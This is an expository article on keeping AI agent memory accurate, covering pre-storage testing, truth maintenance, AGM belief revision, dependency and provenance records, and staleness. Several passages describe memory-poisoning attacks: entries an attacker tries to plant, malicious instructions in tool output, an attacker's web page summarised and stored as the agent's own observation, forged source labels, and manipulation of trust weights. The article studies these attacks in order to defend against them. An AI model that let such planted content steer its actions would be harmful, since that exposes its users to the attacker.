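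How well these tests work also depends on the verifier. A weak one lets errors through, as Reflexion's self-written tests did on MBPP. FGSE used the benchmarks' official checkers, which can compare a database with its correct final state. An agent working in a real company would rarely have a checker as good.

Harmful lessons were rarest on benchmarks where a program can compare the answer exactly or run tests, such as grade-school maths (1.9%) and short programming problems (2.8% and 2.9%). They were most common on two tests of long-term memory (12.4% and 13.1%) and one with malicious instructions in tool output (12.0%). Ten of the 14 benchmarks are above the overall rate of 3.6%, which is hard to reconcile unless the benchmark and overall figures cover different lessons, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

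Facts are harder to test because there is nothing to run. *MemTxn* (2026) uses a gate that checks whether the source material supports a proposed change to memory. The gate accepted all 60 supported entries and rejected all 179 difficult unsupported ones in a test on items not used to develop it. A gate like this can keep invented or distorted facts out of memory, but it can't detect errors in the source.

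### Entries that work alone but not together

An agent often uses several entries at once, and entries that pass their own tests may fail in combination. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studied this in a tightly controlled setting. The researchers left the language models unchanged and trained each skill, such as shifting a string of digits to the left or swapping neighbouring digits, as a block of 20 input vectors placed before the task. When the model received two blocks in a single call and had to apply both skills, average accuracy was at most 7.6%. When it applied them in separate calls, passing the first result to the second, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%.

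Skills trained to work with particular blocks combined reliably only with those blocks. On two models, they did so correctly in 98.0% and 95.3% of cases. When the researchers swapped in other blocks that performed the same operations, each at least 90% accurate alone, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%.

Most agents store text or code, and learned vectors may interfere in ways that written instructions don't. A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to ordinary agent memory. The researchers wrote each skill as a document with a procedure and two worked examples, then had the model edit a record using two documents at once. With the largest model (7 billion parameters), this scored within ten points of applying the skills in two separate calls for 17 of 29 pairs. Ten pairs still interfered, including all six in which the order of the edits mattered. Edits to different fields seldom clashed.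 The models were small and the tasks artificial, so the results are only suggestive for current agents, but they make it risky to assume that lessons that work separately will also work together.

FGSE covers part of this problem because it tests each new lesson on an agent that already has the stored ones, but it will reveal a clash only if a probe triggers both lessons. FGSE did best with about 120 to 150 stored lessons, and a store of 130 has 8,385 possible pairs, too many for a gate to test in practice. A precaution that needs less testing would be to apply skills in separate steps and write out each result before the next step, as the two-call version did.

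### Rejected entries that still affect the agent

A program can also reject an entry and still fail to keep it out. Some programs store the candidate first, check it, and delete it if it fails. *Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory* tests this design against entries an attacker tried to plant. Deletion removed the stored text, but the candidate had been readable until then, and the memory's version number had already advanced. Rejected text can also influence the agent without being stored, by reaching its next turn.

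The paper's alternative removes the agent program's permission to write to memory. Every candidate entry passes through a single gate, which sends its verdict back to the agent's loop. In 150 attack trials, no rejected entry left a trace in storage. Sending the verdict back also cut leakage into the next turn from 100% to 0%. These results cover only entries the gate rejects. It accepted every harmful test entry that matched a permitted source and contained no suspicious keywords, and its protection collapsed when the attacker forged the labels that identify sources.

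Leakage can happen without an attacker. A model that has just proposed a lesson usually has the whole episode in its context, so it can keep acting on the lesson after the gate rejects it. FGSE keeps rejected lessons out of later retrieval, which protects future tasks but not the rest of the current one.

*MemTX* (2026) offers a partial remedy by treating each new belief as tentative. The program blocks tool calls with irreversible effects while any tentative entry is undecided, including one the agent itself proposed. For example, an agent that believes a customer is entitled to a refund can't issue it until the program has accepted or discarded that belief. The blocked call returns the reason, so the agent can settle the entry and try again. Reversible actions go ahead as usual, so the agent can keep working, but a false belief can still influence a search or a draft before the check is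 complete.

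## Truth maintenance and belief revision

Testing a lesson before storing it doesn't stop it from becoming outdated. When something that supports the lesson changes, the agent has to withdraw the lesson and every conclusion it drew from it, while keeping the rest of its memory. Researchers worked on this problem in the 1970s and 1980s for programs that reasoned with explicit rules. Computer scientists built truth maintenance systems, which store the reasons for each belief. Philosophers and logicians developed theories of how a rational believer should change its mind, and the best known of these doesn't include a record of reasons.

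### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, published in 1979, is one part of a larger program. The rest of the program, the reasoner, draws conclusions and reports each one with its grounds. The truth maintenance system stores these reports and works out which conclusions currently have support. Doyle's *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992) gives a simplified definition.

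Every belief is a node, labelled IN if the program currently believes it and OUT if it doesn't. A justification is a stored inference with three parts: a list of nodes that must be IN, a list of nodes that must be OUT, and the node that follows if both conditions hold. A premise has a justification with two empty lists, so the premise is IN unconditionally. Any other node is IN if at least one of its justifications holds and its chain of support isn't circular. OUT doesn't mean false, so "the build passes" and "the build fails" can both be OUT if the program has no grounds for either.

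The rule against circular support would matter for an agent that rewrites its own notes. For example, the agent might store "flag X works" after a test, copy the claim into a summary, and later cite the summary as support for the original entry. If the test turns out to be invalid, the two notes still justify each other, but a truth maintenance system labels both OUT because nothing else supports them.

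Suppose a coding agent believes that the build passes because flag X works, and that flag X works because version 3 of the compiler is installed. These beliefs form a small network, and its premise changes when a user installs version 4.

| Node | Rests on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3 is installed | nothing (premise) | IN | OUT |
| Flag X works | Version 3 is installed | IN | OUT |
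| The build passes | Flag X works | IN | OUT |
| The project has 212 tests | nothing (premise) | IN | IN |

The reasoner removes the justification for "version 3 is installed", so that node goes OUT. The only justification for "flag X works" now fails, so that node goes OUT too, and so does "the build passes". The node for the number of tests doesn't depend on any of these, so it stays IN. The system keeps the failed justifications, so if the user reinstalls version 3, all three nodes come back IN without any new reasoning.

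If the agent instead runs the build on version 4 without flag X and it succeeds, the reasoner adds a second justification for "the build passes", based on that run. The node goes back IN while "flag X works" stays OUT. A belief can lose one justification and still be held, as long as it has another that is independent of the first.

### When beliefs contradict each other

In this example, someone told the program about the upgrade. Often nobody will, and the program has to work backwards from an unexpected result. To do this, it must have recorded "version 3 is installed" as an assumption, a belief that holds unless something else comes IN. The justification would require the node "version 3 was installed on Monday" to be IN and the node "another version has replaced it" to be OUT.

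If a colleague upgrades the compiler on Tuesday without telling anyone and the next build fails, the network has both "the build passes" and "the build fails" IN. The reasoner adds a node that follows from the two together and marks it as a contradiction. Doyle's system then traces the support for this node back to the assumptions behind it, a procedure called dependency-directed backtracking. The only assumption it finds here is that version 3 is still installed. To defeat it, the system adds a justification for "another version has replaced it", based on Monday's installation and the failed build. That node comes IN, and the assumption, the flag, the old belief about the build and the contradiction go OUT.

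The system reached the right answer because its dependency network contained only one assumption to blame. If a network outage had caused the failure, the system would have made the same change and recorded an upgrade that never happened. If the reasoner had stored "version 3 is installed" as a premise, the procedure would have left the contradiction IN, because it never removes premises. Doyle's system keeps beliefs in line with their recorded reasons. This is a weaker guarantee than consistency, and Doyle objects to the common claim that his system keeps beliefs consistent.

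### Labelling beliefs with their assumptions

Doyle's system holds one set of beliefs at a time, so it can't easily compare alternatives. This was a serious limitation for de Kleer (1986), whose *An Assumption-based TMS* grew partly out of work on diagnosing faulty electronic circuits. A diagnostic program assumes that each component works and predicts what a measurement should show. If the prediction is wrong, at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, and the program has to consider several incompatible explanations at once.

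De Kleer's system doesn't label a node IN or OUT. It labels the node with the sets of assumptions under which it holds, called environments. In the compiler example, there might be five assumptions:

- A: version 3 is installed.
- B: version 4 is installed.
- C: the release notes for version 4, which list flag X, are accurate.
- D: the package server is up.
- E: the copies of the packages supplied with version 3 are intact.

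"Flag X works" holds under {A} or {B, C}, and "the packages install" holds under {D} or {A, E}. The build needs both, so the system merges each set in the first label with each set in the second.

| Flag X works under | The packages install under | Merged set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | A, D | kept |
| A | A, E | A, E | kept |
| B, C | D | B, C, D | kept |
| B, C | A, E | A, B, C, E | dropped |

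The system drops the last set because the two versions can't both be installed. It stores the combination {A, B} as a "nogood" and excludes every set that contains it. Even without this conflict, it would drop the last set because a label keeps only the smallest sets and {A, E} already covers it.

Installing version 4 now requires no relabelling. The program checks whether its current assumptions, B, C and D, include one of the sets in the label, and they do. It can just as easily check what would hold after a return to version 3. Doyle's system has to give up one side of a contradiction, but de Kleer's only rules out combining A with B, and keeps the conclusions that follow from either one. An agent that works on several machines with different compilers would need to keep both sets of conclusions.

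The method's drawback is that its labels can become very large. With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments. De Kleer considered the method practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because most environments contain a small contradictory subset, which lets the system rule out many of them together. But if a conclusion rests on ten others, each with two independent sets of support, its label can grow to 1,024 sets. De Kleer concedes that the method suits tasks that require all the solutions, and that making it look for fewer takes extra work. An agent usually needs to know only what is true now, so much of the computation would go into alternatives it never uses.

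Withdrawing an inference is harder than withdrawing an assumption. If the inference helped establish a nogood, the system might have to revise every label in the network. De Kleer therefore recommends attaching an extra assumption, roughly "this step is sound", to any inference that might be wrong, and contradicting that assumption to withdraw the inference. Almost every lesson an agent draws from experience might be wrong, so nearly every one would add an assumption.

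### The AGM theory of belief change

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, took a more abstract approach. Their theory, known as AGM after their initials, sets out conditions that any rational change of belief should meet, rather than describing a program. It represents beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains all its logical consequences. No real believer reasons that perfectly, so K is better understood as what the believer is committed to accepting.

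The theory has three operations:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and everything that now follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes enough that p no longer follows, and adds nothing.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever is necessary to keep the result consistent.

Revising a belief set K to accept p means first giving up ¬p (contraction) and then adding p (expansion), so K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

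Most of the difficulty is in contraction. The guiding principle is minimal change, giving up as little as possible, but logic alone doesn't determine which beliefs to give up. Suppose a believer holds that version 3 is installed and that flag X works on version 3, and then has to stop believing that flag X works. Dropping either belief would be enough. AGM considers all the largest subsets of the belief set K that don't imply the unwanted sentence, uses a selection function to choose the best of them, and keeps only what the chosen subsets have in common.

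Peter Gärdenfors later proposed an ordering called epistemic entrenchment to guide the choice, with the least entrenched beliefs given up first. He suggested that general laws should usually outrank single facts because they explain more. This could be bad advice for an agent's memory, where general rules are often inferred from one or two attempts and single facts may come straight from a tool's output. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, note that the theory gives little guidance on where such orderings should come from. They add that exact AGM revision is co-NP-complete in the worst case, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

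AGM revision always accepts the new sentence. An agent that treated its latest observation this way would abandon a well-supported belief after one misleading timeout. Later theories relax this requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), semi-revision accepts a conflicting sentence only if it has more value than the beliefs it contradicts.

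### The dispute over recovery

Recovery is the most disputed of the AGM conditions. It requires that if a believer gives up p and then adds it back, every belief in the original set K returns, so K is a subset of (K ÷ p) + p. This seems right for someone who stops believing she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds it.

Recovery seems wrong in other cases. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source reports that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery would then restore the belief that she had both a son and a daughter, even though the only source for that belief was the novel.

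This happens because K contains all its logical consequences. Anyone who believes that Cleopatra had a son is also committed to "if she had a child, she had a son". Giving up the belief that she had a child doesn't require giving up that conditional, so a minimal change keeps it. When the belief that she had a child is added back, it and the conditional together imply that she had a son.

One way to avoid the problem is to keep a belief base, a list of the beliefs held in their own right, and discard any derived belief that loses its support. Recovery doesn't hold for belief bases, but it has been harder to avoid for closed sets. Under one alternative, severe withdrawal, for any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, giving up at least one of them removes the other, even if one is about a parked car and the other about Shakespeare. A truth maintenance system would handle the Cleopatra case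 correctly because it records where each belief came from. The belief that she had a son rests on the book, so it stays OUT when the reliable source brings the belief that she had a child back IN.

### Whether reasons must be remembered

Doyle distinguishes two approaches to belief revision, the foundations approach and the coherence approach. In the foundations approach, a believer should hold a belief only if there is a satisfactory reason for it. In the coherence approach, where a belief came from doesn't matter as long as the belief fits with the others, and the believer should keep as many beliefs as possible.

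The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued for the coherence approach in *Change in View* (1986). As Doyle reports the argument, reason-keeping is psychologically unrealistic because experiments show that people rarely remember the reasons for their beliefs. If every belief needed a remembered reason, people would have to give up much of what they know. Harman also objected that the foundations approach gives up beliefs too readily. Gärdenfors added that storing reasons takes too much computation, and that it may be unnecessary because one can sometimes reconstruct them from the entrenchment ordering.

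Doyle replies that his system is conservative too. When the reasons change and several new sets of beliefs would fit them, it is designed to choose one as close as possible to the old set, though it only approximates this because the exact calculation is slow. He also argues that updating any ordering detailed enough to recover the reasons takes at least as much work as updating the reasons themselves.

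*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* proves that the two theories are equivalent. That weakens the claim that either one is more rational, but it doesn't settle which is easier to build or what a program should store. In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, Pollock and Gillies reject theories that use only a believer's beliefs and the logical relations between them. They argue that revision also depends on the arguments behind the beliefs, and that these arguments can be defeated.

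An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their point. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to. AGM can reproduce this difference by giving Abe and Bob different selection functions, but those functions then have to contain the information that a record of reasons would have provided.

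Harman's observation about people is a weak argument against storing reasons in an agent's memory, since a program can easily save a few lines of evidence with each lesson. It is more useful as a warning about entries that already lack reasons, because a strict foundations rule would delete all of them, including many that are true.

### What natural-language memory lacks

These theories start from beliefs that someone has already put into a suitable form. An agent's notes are seldom in such a form, even in the few places where they include reasons.

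A truth maintenance system can withdraw a conclusion when a premise fails only if the premise is recorded in its network. In the Eko experiment, Agent 9 noted that the rock couldn't be placed but didn't record the height it had tried from, so the entry contained no premise that could be marked OUT when a later attempt from higher up worked. In the compiler example, the agent would have to record that flag X had worked on version 3, even though it had no particular reason at the time to think the version mattered.

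De Kleer's system also depends on the reasoner giving the same belief the same node every time. A memory file might state one belief twice, as "the build needs flag X" and "never compile without X", in different places and with different histories. If the program withdraws one, the other still guides the agent.

Doyle's system attaches no meaning to its nodes, so the reasoner has to identify which ones contradict each other. That is easy for "x = 1" and "x = 2", but "flag X works" and "flag X is ignored on ARM machines" conflict only if the first note covers ARM machines. A language model can judge such cases, but it can miss a real conflict or report a false one.

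The inferences are the weakest part of this approach. In de Kleer's system, a justification means that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. But a lesson usually rests on a step like the one from "the flag worked in one build" to "the flag works", where the conclusion doesn't follow. The program may also store the wrong dependencies, because a model asked to justify a lesson can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with how it reached the lesson. If a dependency is missing, the program keeps using a stale conclusion after its real support has gone, and a spurious dependency can make it remove a sound conclusion. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe *PACMI* as a truth maintenance system for agent memory in natural language. Their tests avoid the problem of wrong dependencies by taking the dependencies from the benchmark's annotations.

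## Recording evidence and dependencies in agent memory

Agents seldom record the basis for their conclusions, so several research groups want them to store each memory entry with its source, its evidence and the premises it depends on. When a premise no longer holds, the agent can find every entry that depends on it and stop using those entries, while still using the others.

When something changes, an agent without such records can either carry on as before or distrust everything it stored earlier. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected loss from each choice in a small example. An agent remembers whether one project is complete and whether a second has a valid audit receipt, and a third can go ahead only if both are true. Each is as likely to be true as false. A wrong decision carries a loss of 1/4 on either of the first two projects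 and 1/2 on the third. If the receipt later becomes invalid, an agent that keeps its old plan has an expected loss of 1/4. An agent that resets both memories has an expected loss of 1/8, because half the time it repeats a project it had already finished. An agent that corrects only the receipt has no loss.

### What to store with an entry

The proposals differ in how much they add. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, add one field, a list of what a result rests on. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, also record when, for whom and for what task an entry holds. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, add a cryptographic signature and a list of the earlier entries that influenced each new one. Together they propose roughly these fields:

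| Field | What it lets the program do |
|---|---|
| Source (a session, file or tool result) | Go back to the original and see if it has changed |
| Writer and signature | Reject entries from unknown writers and entries that someone has altered |
| Exact version of the thing described | Avoid applying a result for version 3 to version 4 |
| Time of writing and period of validity | Leave out an entry whose period has ended |
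| Users, roles and tasks it applies to | Withhold the entry from an agent without permission or with a different job |
| Premises or parent entries | Withdraw the entry when one of them fails |
| Replacement status | Keep an old value for questions about the past without treating it as current |

The program can fill in most of these, since it has access to the time, the session and the writer. The premises are harder to record because a model has to identify which of the facts in its context the entry depends on. If it leaves one out, the program won't withdraw the entry when that fact changes.

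### How Tether withdraws an old verdict

Wang and colleagues built Tether, a system for agents that publish software, datasets and similar objects to online registries. These agents should verify an object before publishing it, and a memory lets them skip checks they have already made.

In one test history, the user gives the agent a list of components. Version 2 of a library called grouse uses version 3 of a machine-learning model called aspen, which is signed with a cryptographic key, onyx version 4. The agent checks all three and stores the verdicts that they passed. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a security notice that the key's owner has revoked it. The notice names only onyx. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish grouse. A search of the memory returns the record that grouse passed, which was true when the agent wrote it, but nothing about onyx. An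 agent with an ordinary memory of facts published the library.

The rule for passing covers the whole chain. A version v passes if nothing is wrong with v itself and every version it directly rests on also passes:

pass(v) = own(v) and pass(u₁) and … and pass(uₙ),

where own(v) means that v has no fault of its own and u₁ to uₙ are the versions v rests on. The same rule applies to each u, so revoking onyx makes aspen fail, which makes grouse fail.

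After each session, a model reads the transcript and about ten related records from memory, then writes new records of one sentence each. Some state facts, such as which key signs which model. Others give a verdict of true (passed), false (failed) or null (not established) on one exact version. The model may record a pass only when the verification tool returned one. Tether adds a derived_from field to the verdict, listing the versions it depends on. For example, the entry for grouse lists aspen version 3, and the entry for aspen lists onyx version 4. The model can easily write these links at this point because the transcript includes the component list.

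When the agent asks for its memories, ordinary code follows the links through the entire store, including records the search didn't return. It treats a version as bad if that version's verdict is false or null, or if any record or link mentions a higher version of the same object. It then shows the agent null in place of every passing verdict that leads back to a bad version. In the example, the agent finds no valid pass for grouse, runs the check, learns that the library fails and holds it back.

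Tether leaves the stored record unchanged and recalculates the withdrawals each time. It can turn a pass into a null but never the reverse. Wang and colleagues tried writing the nulls into the store, which raised the share of failing dependants that the agent published from 0.3% to 2.0%. The model that writes the records then read nulls that had not come from any session, and it sometimes changed them back to passes.

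The rule about higher versions is a precaution. A new release isn't evidence that the old one is faulty, but with a re-check the program doesn't need a way to tell which version changes are harmless. The rule withdrew 9.6% of the passing verdicts on versions that still passed. A fresh check doesn't clear such a withdrawal, so the agent has to repeat the check each time it needs that version.

The derived_from list works like one of Doyle's justifications, in which every premise has to hold. This suits verification, where one bad component is enough to fail the whole object. It would suit lessons less well, because two separate experiments can support the same lesson. If both were in a single list, the lesson would be withdrawn when either failed, whereas Doyle's system would keep it as long as the other still held.

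### Results on FALLOUT

To test Tether, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called FALLOUT. Its main set has 60 synthetic histories about software, research and manufacturing, with 720 requests to publish 2,903 objects. Each failure comes at least five sessions after the verdicts it undermines, and any notice names only the object that failed. Every memory system receives the same conversations. The agent ran on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. It could check any object at a cost of one unit, but was instructed to rely on memory where memory settled the question.

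The comparison included three existing systems. Mem0 extracts facts from conversations and updates them, A-Mem links related notes, and Graphiti keeps a dated graph of facts and retires a fact when a newer one contradicts it. The table covers objects whose fault came from something they depended on.

| Memory | Failing objects published (%) | Checks per object, all requests |
|---|---|---|
| None (check everything) | 0 | 1.00 |
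| Plain facts, without links | 61.9 | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2 | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9 | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7 | 0.83 |
| Withdraw all earlier verdicts after any failure | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3 | 0.63 |

With Tether, the agent published 4 of 1,364 such objects, compared with 844 with plain facts, and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Withdrawing all verdicts was as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether. That gap would probably grow in real use, because failures keep occurring and an agent that withdrew all verdicts each time would end up checking nearly everything.

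Plain memory mostly failed because the agent never saw the relevant fact. When the agent relied on an outdated pass and its search had returned nothing about the failed component, it published 645 of 657 objects. With a record of the failure in view, it still published 199 of 318. Even when both the model writing the records and the agent reading them could see the entire store, the agent published 25% of the objects with an upstream fault.

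A-Mem had the same problem in a milder form. The text it gave the agent named the failed component for over 99% of the affected objects, and the agent stayed fairly safe mainly by re-checking most things. Graphiti's method of retiring contradicted facts doesn't work well here, because "onyx is revoked" doesn't contradict "grouse passed". The method often missed even direct contradictions, retiring only 90 of 184 facts that recorded a pass for an object that had since failed.

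Tether published 2.2% of the objects that had themselves failed, slightly worse than plain memory's 1.2%. All of these errors came from notices that the user mentioned while asking for something else. The model recorded the news but left the old verdict in place, and links can't help in that case.

### When the links are incomplete

In the main test, the user always states what an object depends on in the same message that asks the agent to verify it. Users don't always do this in real conversations, so Wang and colleagues made a variant in which the dependencies could arrive in a separate session. The agent published 0.6% of the objects with an upstream fault when the dependencies came with the verdict, 9.4% when they came in an earlier session, and 22.1% when they came in a later one.

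The increase came from missing links. If the relations arrived first, the model recorded a link when, and only when, the search returned the relevant fact. If they arrived last, it had to go back and amend a verdict unrelated to anything else in the session, and it often didn't. The agent published 1 of 370 failing objects when the chain of links was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. In this variant, it published fewer failing objects with A-Mem and Graphiti (2–3%) because it re-checked nearly everything. When instructed to trust passing verdicts, it published 37% with A-Mem, 26% with Graphiti and 12% with Tether.

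Longer chains of dependencies are more likely to have a missing link. If each link has a probability p of being absent, a chain of d links has a gap with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵈ. With 10% of links missing and a fault three links away, that is 27%. Plain memory published 71% of objects at least that far from the fault, so Tether would be expected to publish about 19%. When the researchers deleted links at random, the error rates were close to the formula's predictions. Adding false links led only to extra checks, so a model writing these records should include doubtful dependencies.

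Results also depend on the model that writes the records. With two Qwen models doing both the writing and the publishing, Tether let through 11% and 30% of the objects with an upstream fault, compared with 0.6% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The weaker writer omitted from the record 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, compared with 1.7% for gpt-6-luna.

Wang and colleagues also replayed 24 real security advisories for the Go programming language. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a re-check, the agent with plain memory published 62% of the affected dependants and the agent with Tether none. When the user only mentioned the advisory, the agent with Tether still published none, but it published 54% without the rule about higher versions.

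These are good results for dependencies that someone has written down, although the same researchers designed both the system and the benchmark. They didn't test dependencies that a model would have to infer. Most lessons would require such inference, because no component list states what a piece of advice depends on.

### Noticing a change and repairing the entry

Tether can withdraw verdicts freely because the verification tool gives the right answer when the agent asks again. In other cases, an agent often has to work out the new value itself. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the two steps separately, using entries that a model derives from a person's records. One entry lists the person's "important contacts", which the person defines as anyone with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. The list can become wrong if someone deletes a meeting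 or the person changes the definition.

For entries that should have changed,

accuracy = (1 − m) × r + m × a,

where m is the share of changes the memory missed, r is the accuracy of the entries it worked out again, and a is the accuracy of those it didn't. Catching every change instead of none is therefore worth r − a. For entries that depend on a personal definition, Qwen3.5-9B got 6.7% right after noticing a change in the definition, and 7.5% of the answers were right when the memory never noticed. Detecting the change achieved nothing because the model couldn't do the calculation. Exact recomputation by a program got all of them right, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8% right across the changes tested when it could read every relevant record.

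Xu and colleagues also found that dependency records miss changes when they rely on the model's own citations. A memory that watched only the groups of records the model had cited missed 16.9% of the changed entries after edits to the records and 32.4% after a change of definition. Most of the missed changes came from records that became relevant later. For example, if the person starts meeting a new colleague every week on separate business, the colleague belongs on the list, but none of the meetings behind the old list has changed. Watching the whole calendar would catch this, but in these tests watching whole sources also flagged at least 99% of the unchanged entries, so nearly everything would have to be redone. Doyle's system could represent the missing premise as a belief that must stay OUT, such as "someone else has enough meetings", but the model would have to identify and record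 it.

### Letting a model infer what has changed

In PACMI and TRACE, a model judges whether new evidence undermines an old entry. Wang and colleagues' PACMI uses the model only for this first step. Suppose a user who lived in Sydney moves to San Francisco. The model compares the new information with each stored memory and labels the relation, for example as an update, a contradiction or unrelated. Fixed rules then carry the change along the dependency links. The old address becomes "superseded", a claim it supports becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used that claim becomes "historical only". A memory on a similar topic stays active if no link connects it to the address. PACMI ranks outdated entries lower for questions about the present but doesn't delete them, so the agent can still say where the user used to live.

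On 100 test cases with three questions each, PACMI answered 99% correctly, while the best competitor, a version of A-Mem, reached 90%. The whole difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact. PACMI has a separate step that looks for such questions, and without it accuracy fell to 83%. Without spreading along dependency links, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The benchmark supplied these links, and the test was too small to show much about them because each case had six old memories and the answering model nearly always saw the new evidence.

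The tests give a good reason to keep superseded entries. A competing method that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly, because it had overwritten the answers.

TRACE can also find dependencies that nobody recorded. It is for an agent that rejoins a team after its teammates have changed the plan. In the paper's example, an agent's saved itinerary still names a hotel that the team has replaced. The program first removes entries that have a recorded replacement, have been revoked or have expired. A model then scans events from the agent's absence for any that might undermine the remaining entries, and a second step checks each suspected pair of event and entry. The entries left must also pass checks on permission, time, relevance and source. If those that pass don't cover the agent's unfinished duties, the program resets or blocks the return.

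Xiong and colleagues tested TRACE on cases where an event undermines a memory without mentioning it. With a Qwen model, TRACE was 52% accurate, compared with 30% for the best of five simpler policies. The corresponding figures were 89% and 70% with Gemini, and 54% and 27% with DeepSeek. Removing the inference step lowered accuracy with Qwen by 26 points. When the events explicitly stated what they replaced, TRACE had no consistent advantage.

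In a test of agents returning to a team, TRACE kept 93–98% of the valid information and rejected 98–99% of the invalid information. Restoring all the old notes brought back the invalid information, while clearing them all lost the valid information too. But better memory didn't lead to better answers with Qwen, where the agent answered 96.4% of questions correctly after clearing its notes and 94.3% with TRACE.

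Inferring dependencies takes more computation than following stored links. Tether follows its links in less than a tenth of a millisecond with no model call, while TRACE used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the simpler policies. In a separate comparison, a system that updates its records as each event arrives scored 81% to TRACE's 59%, but used four times as many tokens. TRACE's score fell from 73% to 43% after long absences, as the token count roughly doubled. It seems sensible to follow recorded links where they exist and use a model for the rest, which is roughly the order TRACE uses.

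### When the source label is false

All these systems assume that the record of an entry's origin is correct, but sometimes it is wrong. For example, an agent might read a web page that an attacker controls, summarise it, and store the summary under its own name. A later task would then retrieve the summary as one of the agent's own observations. A digital signature doesn't help, because it shows only that the agent wrote the entry.

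Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage passes distrust from each memory entry to the entries it influenced. Each signed entry lists the memories and outside text the model had in view when writing it, with a weight from 0 to 1 for each source's influence. The entry takes the lowest trust level among the sources whose weight exceeds a threshold. A summary that draws heavily on an untrusted web page is therefore untrusted, and so is any later note that draws heavily on that summary. The agent can still read such notes, but the program blocks sensitive actions, such as payments, that rely on them. In a scripted test with three kinds of attack, MemLineage stopped all three, while signatures alone stopped one.

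The main weakness is in the weights. In one of the test settings, the weight starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% with each rewriting, so by the fifth step it is about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the program would ignore that link, and it treats an entry with no strong parents as trusted. An attacker could have the same effect by manipulating the model that assigns the weights into scoring a link low. Ouyang and Hou take precautions against this but acknowledge that some risk remains.

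### What the record proves

Even a complete and honest record shows only where a claim came from, not whether it is true. TRACE explicitly describes its source check as confirming that an entry has a receipt for its source, without certifying what the source said.

The record may not even show that the source supports the claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that influenced it. A false memory, for example, can cause an action without justifying it. MemLineage's weighted links record influence, which a defence against attackers needs. Tether's links record support, because the rule for passing defines what counts as a premise. Free-form lessons usually have no such rule, so a model filling in the evidence field may simply list what it had been reading.

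Withdrawing an entry when its evidence no longer holds works well for stale entries but does little about a lesson that was wrong from the start. Suppose Eko's Agent 7 had linked its rule against stacking blocks with Place to the error messages from its third hour. Those messages were real and nothing later would make them false, so the rule would stay. A link to the full trajectory would at least let a person or another model see that the agent's own body had been in the way. They could also use the links to check whether several entries repeating the rule all came from that one hour.

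## Expiry, decaying confidence and checks at the moment of use

Dependency links help only when the agent's memory receives notice of a change, and a test before storage shows only that an entry was correct when tested. Some developers therefore make entries count for less over time unless something renews them, or have the agent check an entry just before acting on it.

An agent can't tell what has changed by re-reading its notes. When a server changes a table of data, nothing in the agent's own context reflects the change, as Wu (2026) notes in *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory*. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) uses the phrase "stale-but-confident" for what results, which is that a search finds the outdated entry as easily as before and the agent acts on it without hesitation. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark by Chao and others in which agents frequently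 acted on outdated entries in this way.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often an ordinary search returns the outdated version of a fact. It stored, in date order, each version of 892 Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. On 468 test questions about the current value, ranking entries by similarity put an outdated version first 53% of the time, because the old and new versions name the same person and match the question about equally well. A bonus for recent entries cut this to 20%, and sorting the two best matches by date cut it to 5%.

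Both fixes need trustworthy dates, and both leave the old version further down the results, where it can still mislead the model reading them. One comparison tested two methods that always ranked the same statement first. One method had replaced outdated versions in storage, while the other had kept everything. When the results didn't show dates, replacing outdated versions made one model 29.5 points more accurate and another 65.6 points more accurate than keeping everything.

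### Lifetimes, half-lives and renewal

The simplest rule is a fixed lifetime, after which the program deletes the entry. HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, lets a server state how long a copy of a page stays fresh. After that, the browser keeps its copy and asks the server whether it is still current before downloading a new one.

Other systems reduce an entry's standing gradually. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a runtime for agents that calculates a fact's confidence as

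confidence after t days = initial confidence × 2^(−t/h),

where h is the half-life, 30 days by default. A fact stored at 0.8 falls to 0.4 after 30 days and 0.2 after 60. The program does this calculation whenever it reads the fact and never changes the stored number, so a developer who later finds 30 days too short can choose a longer half-life and recover the old entries at their proper strength.

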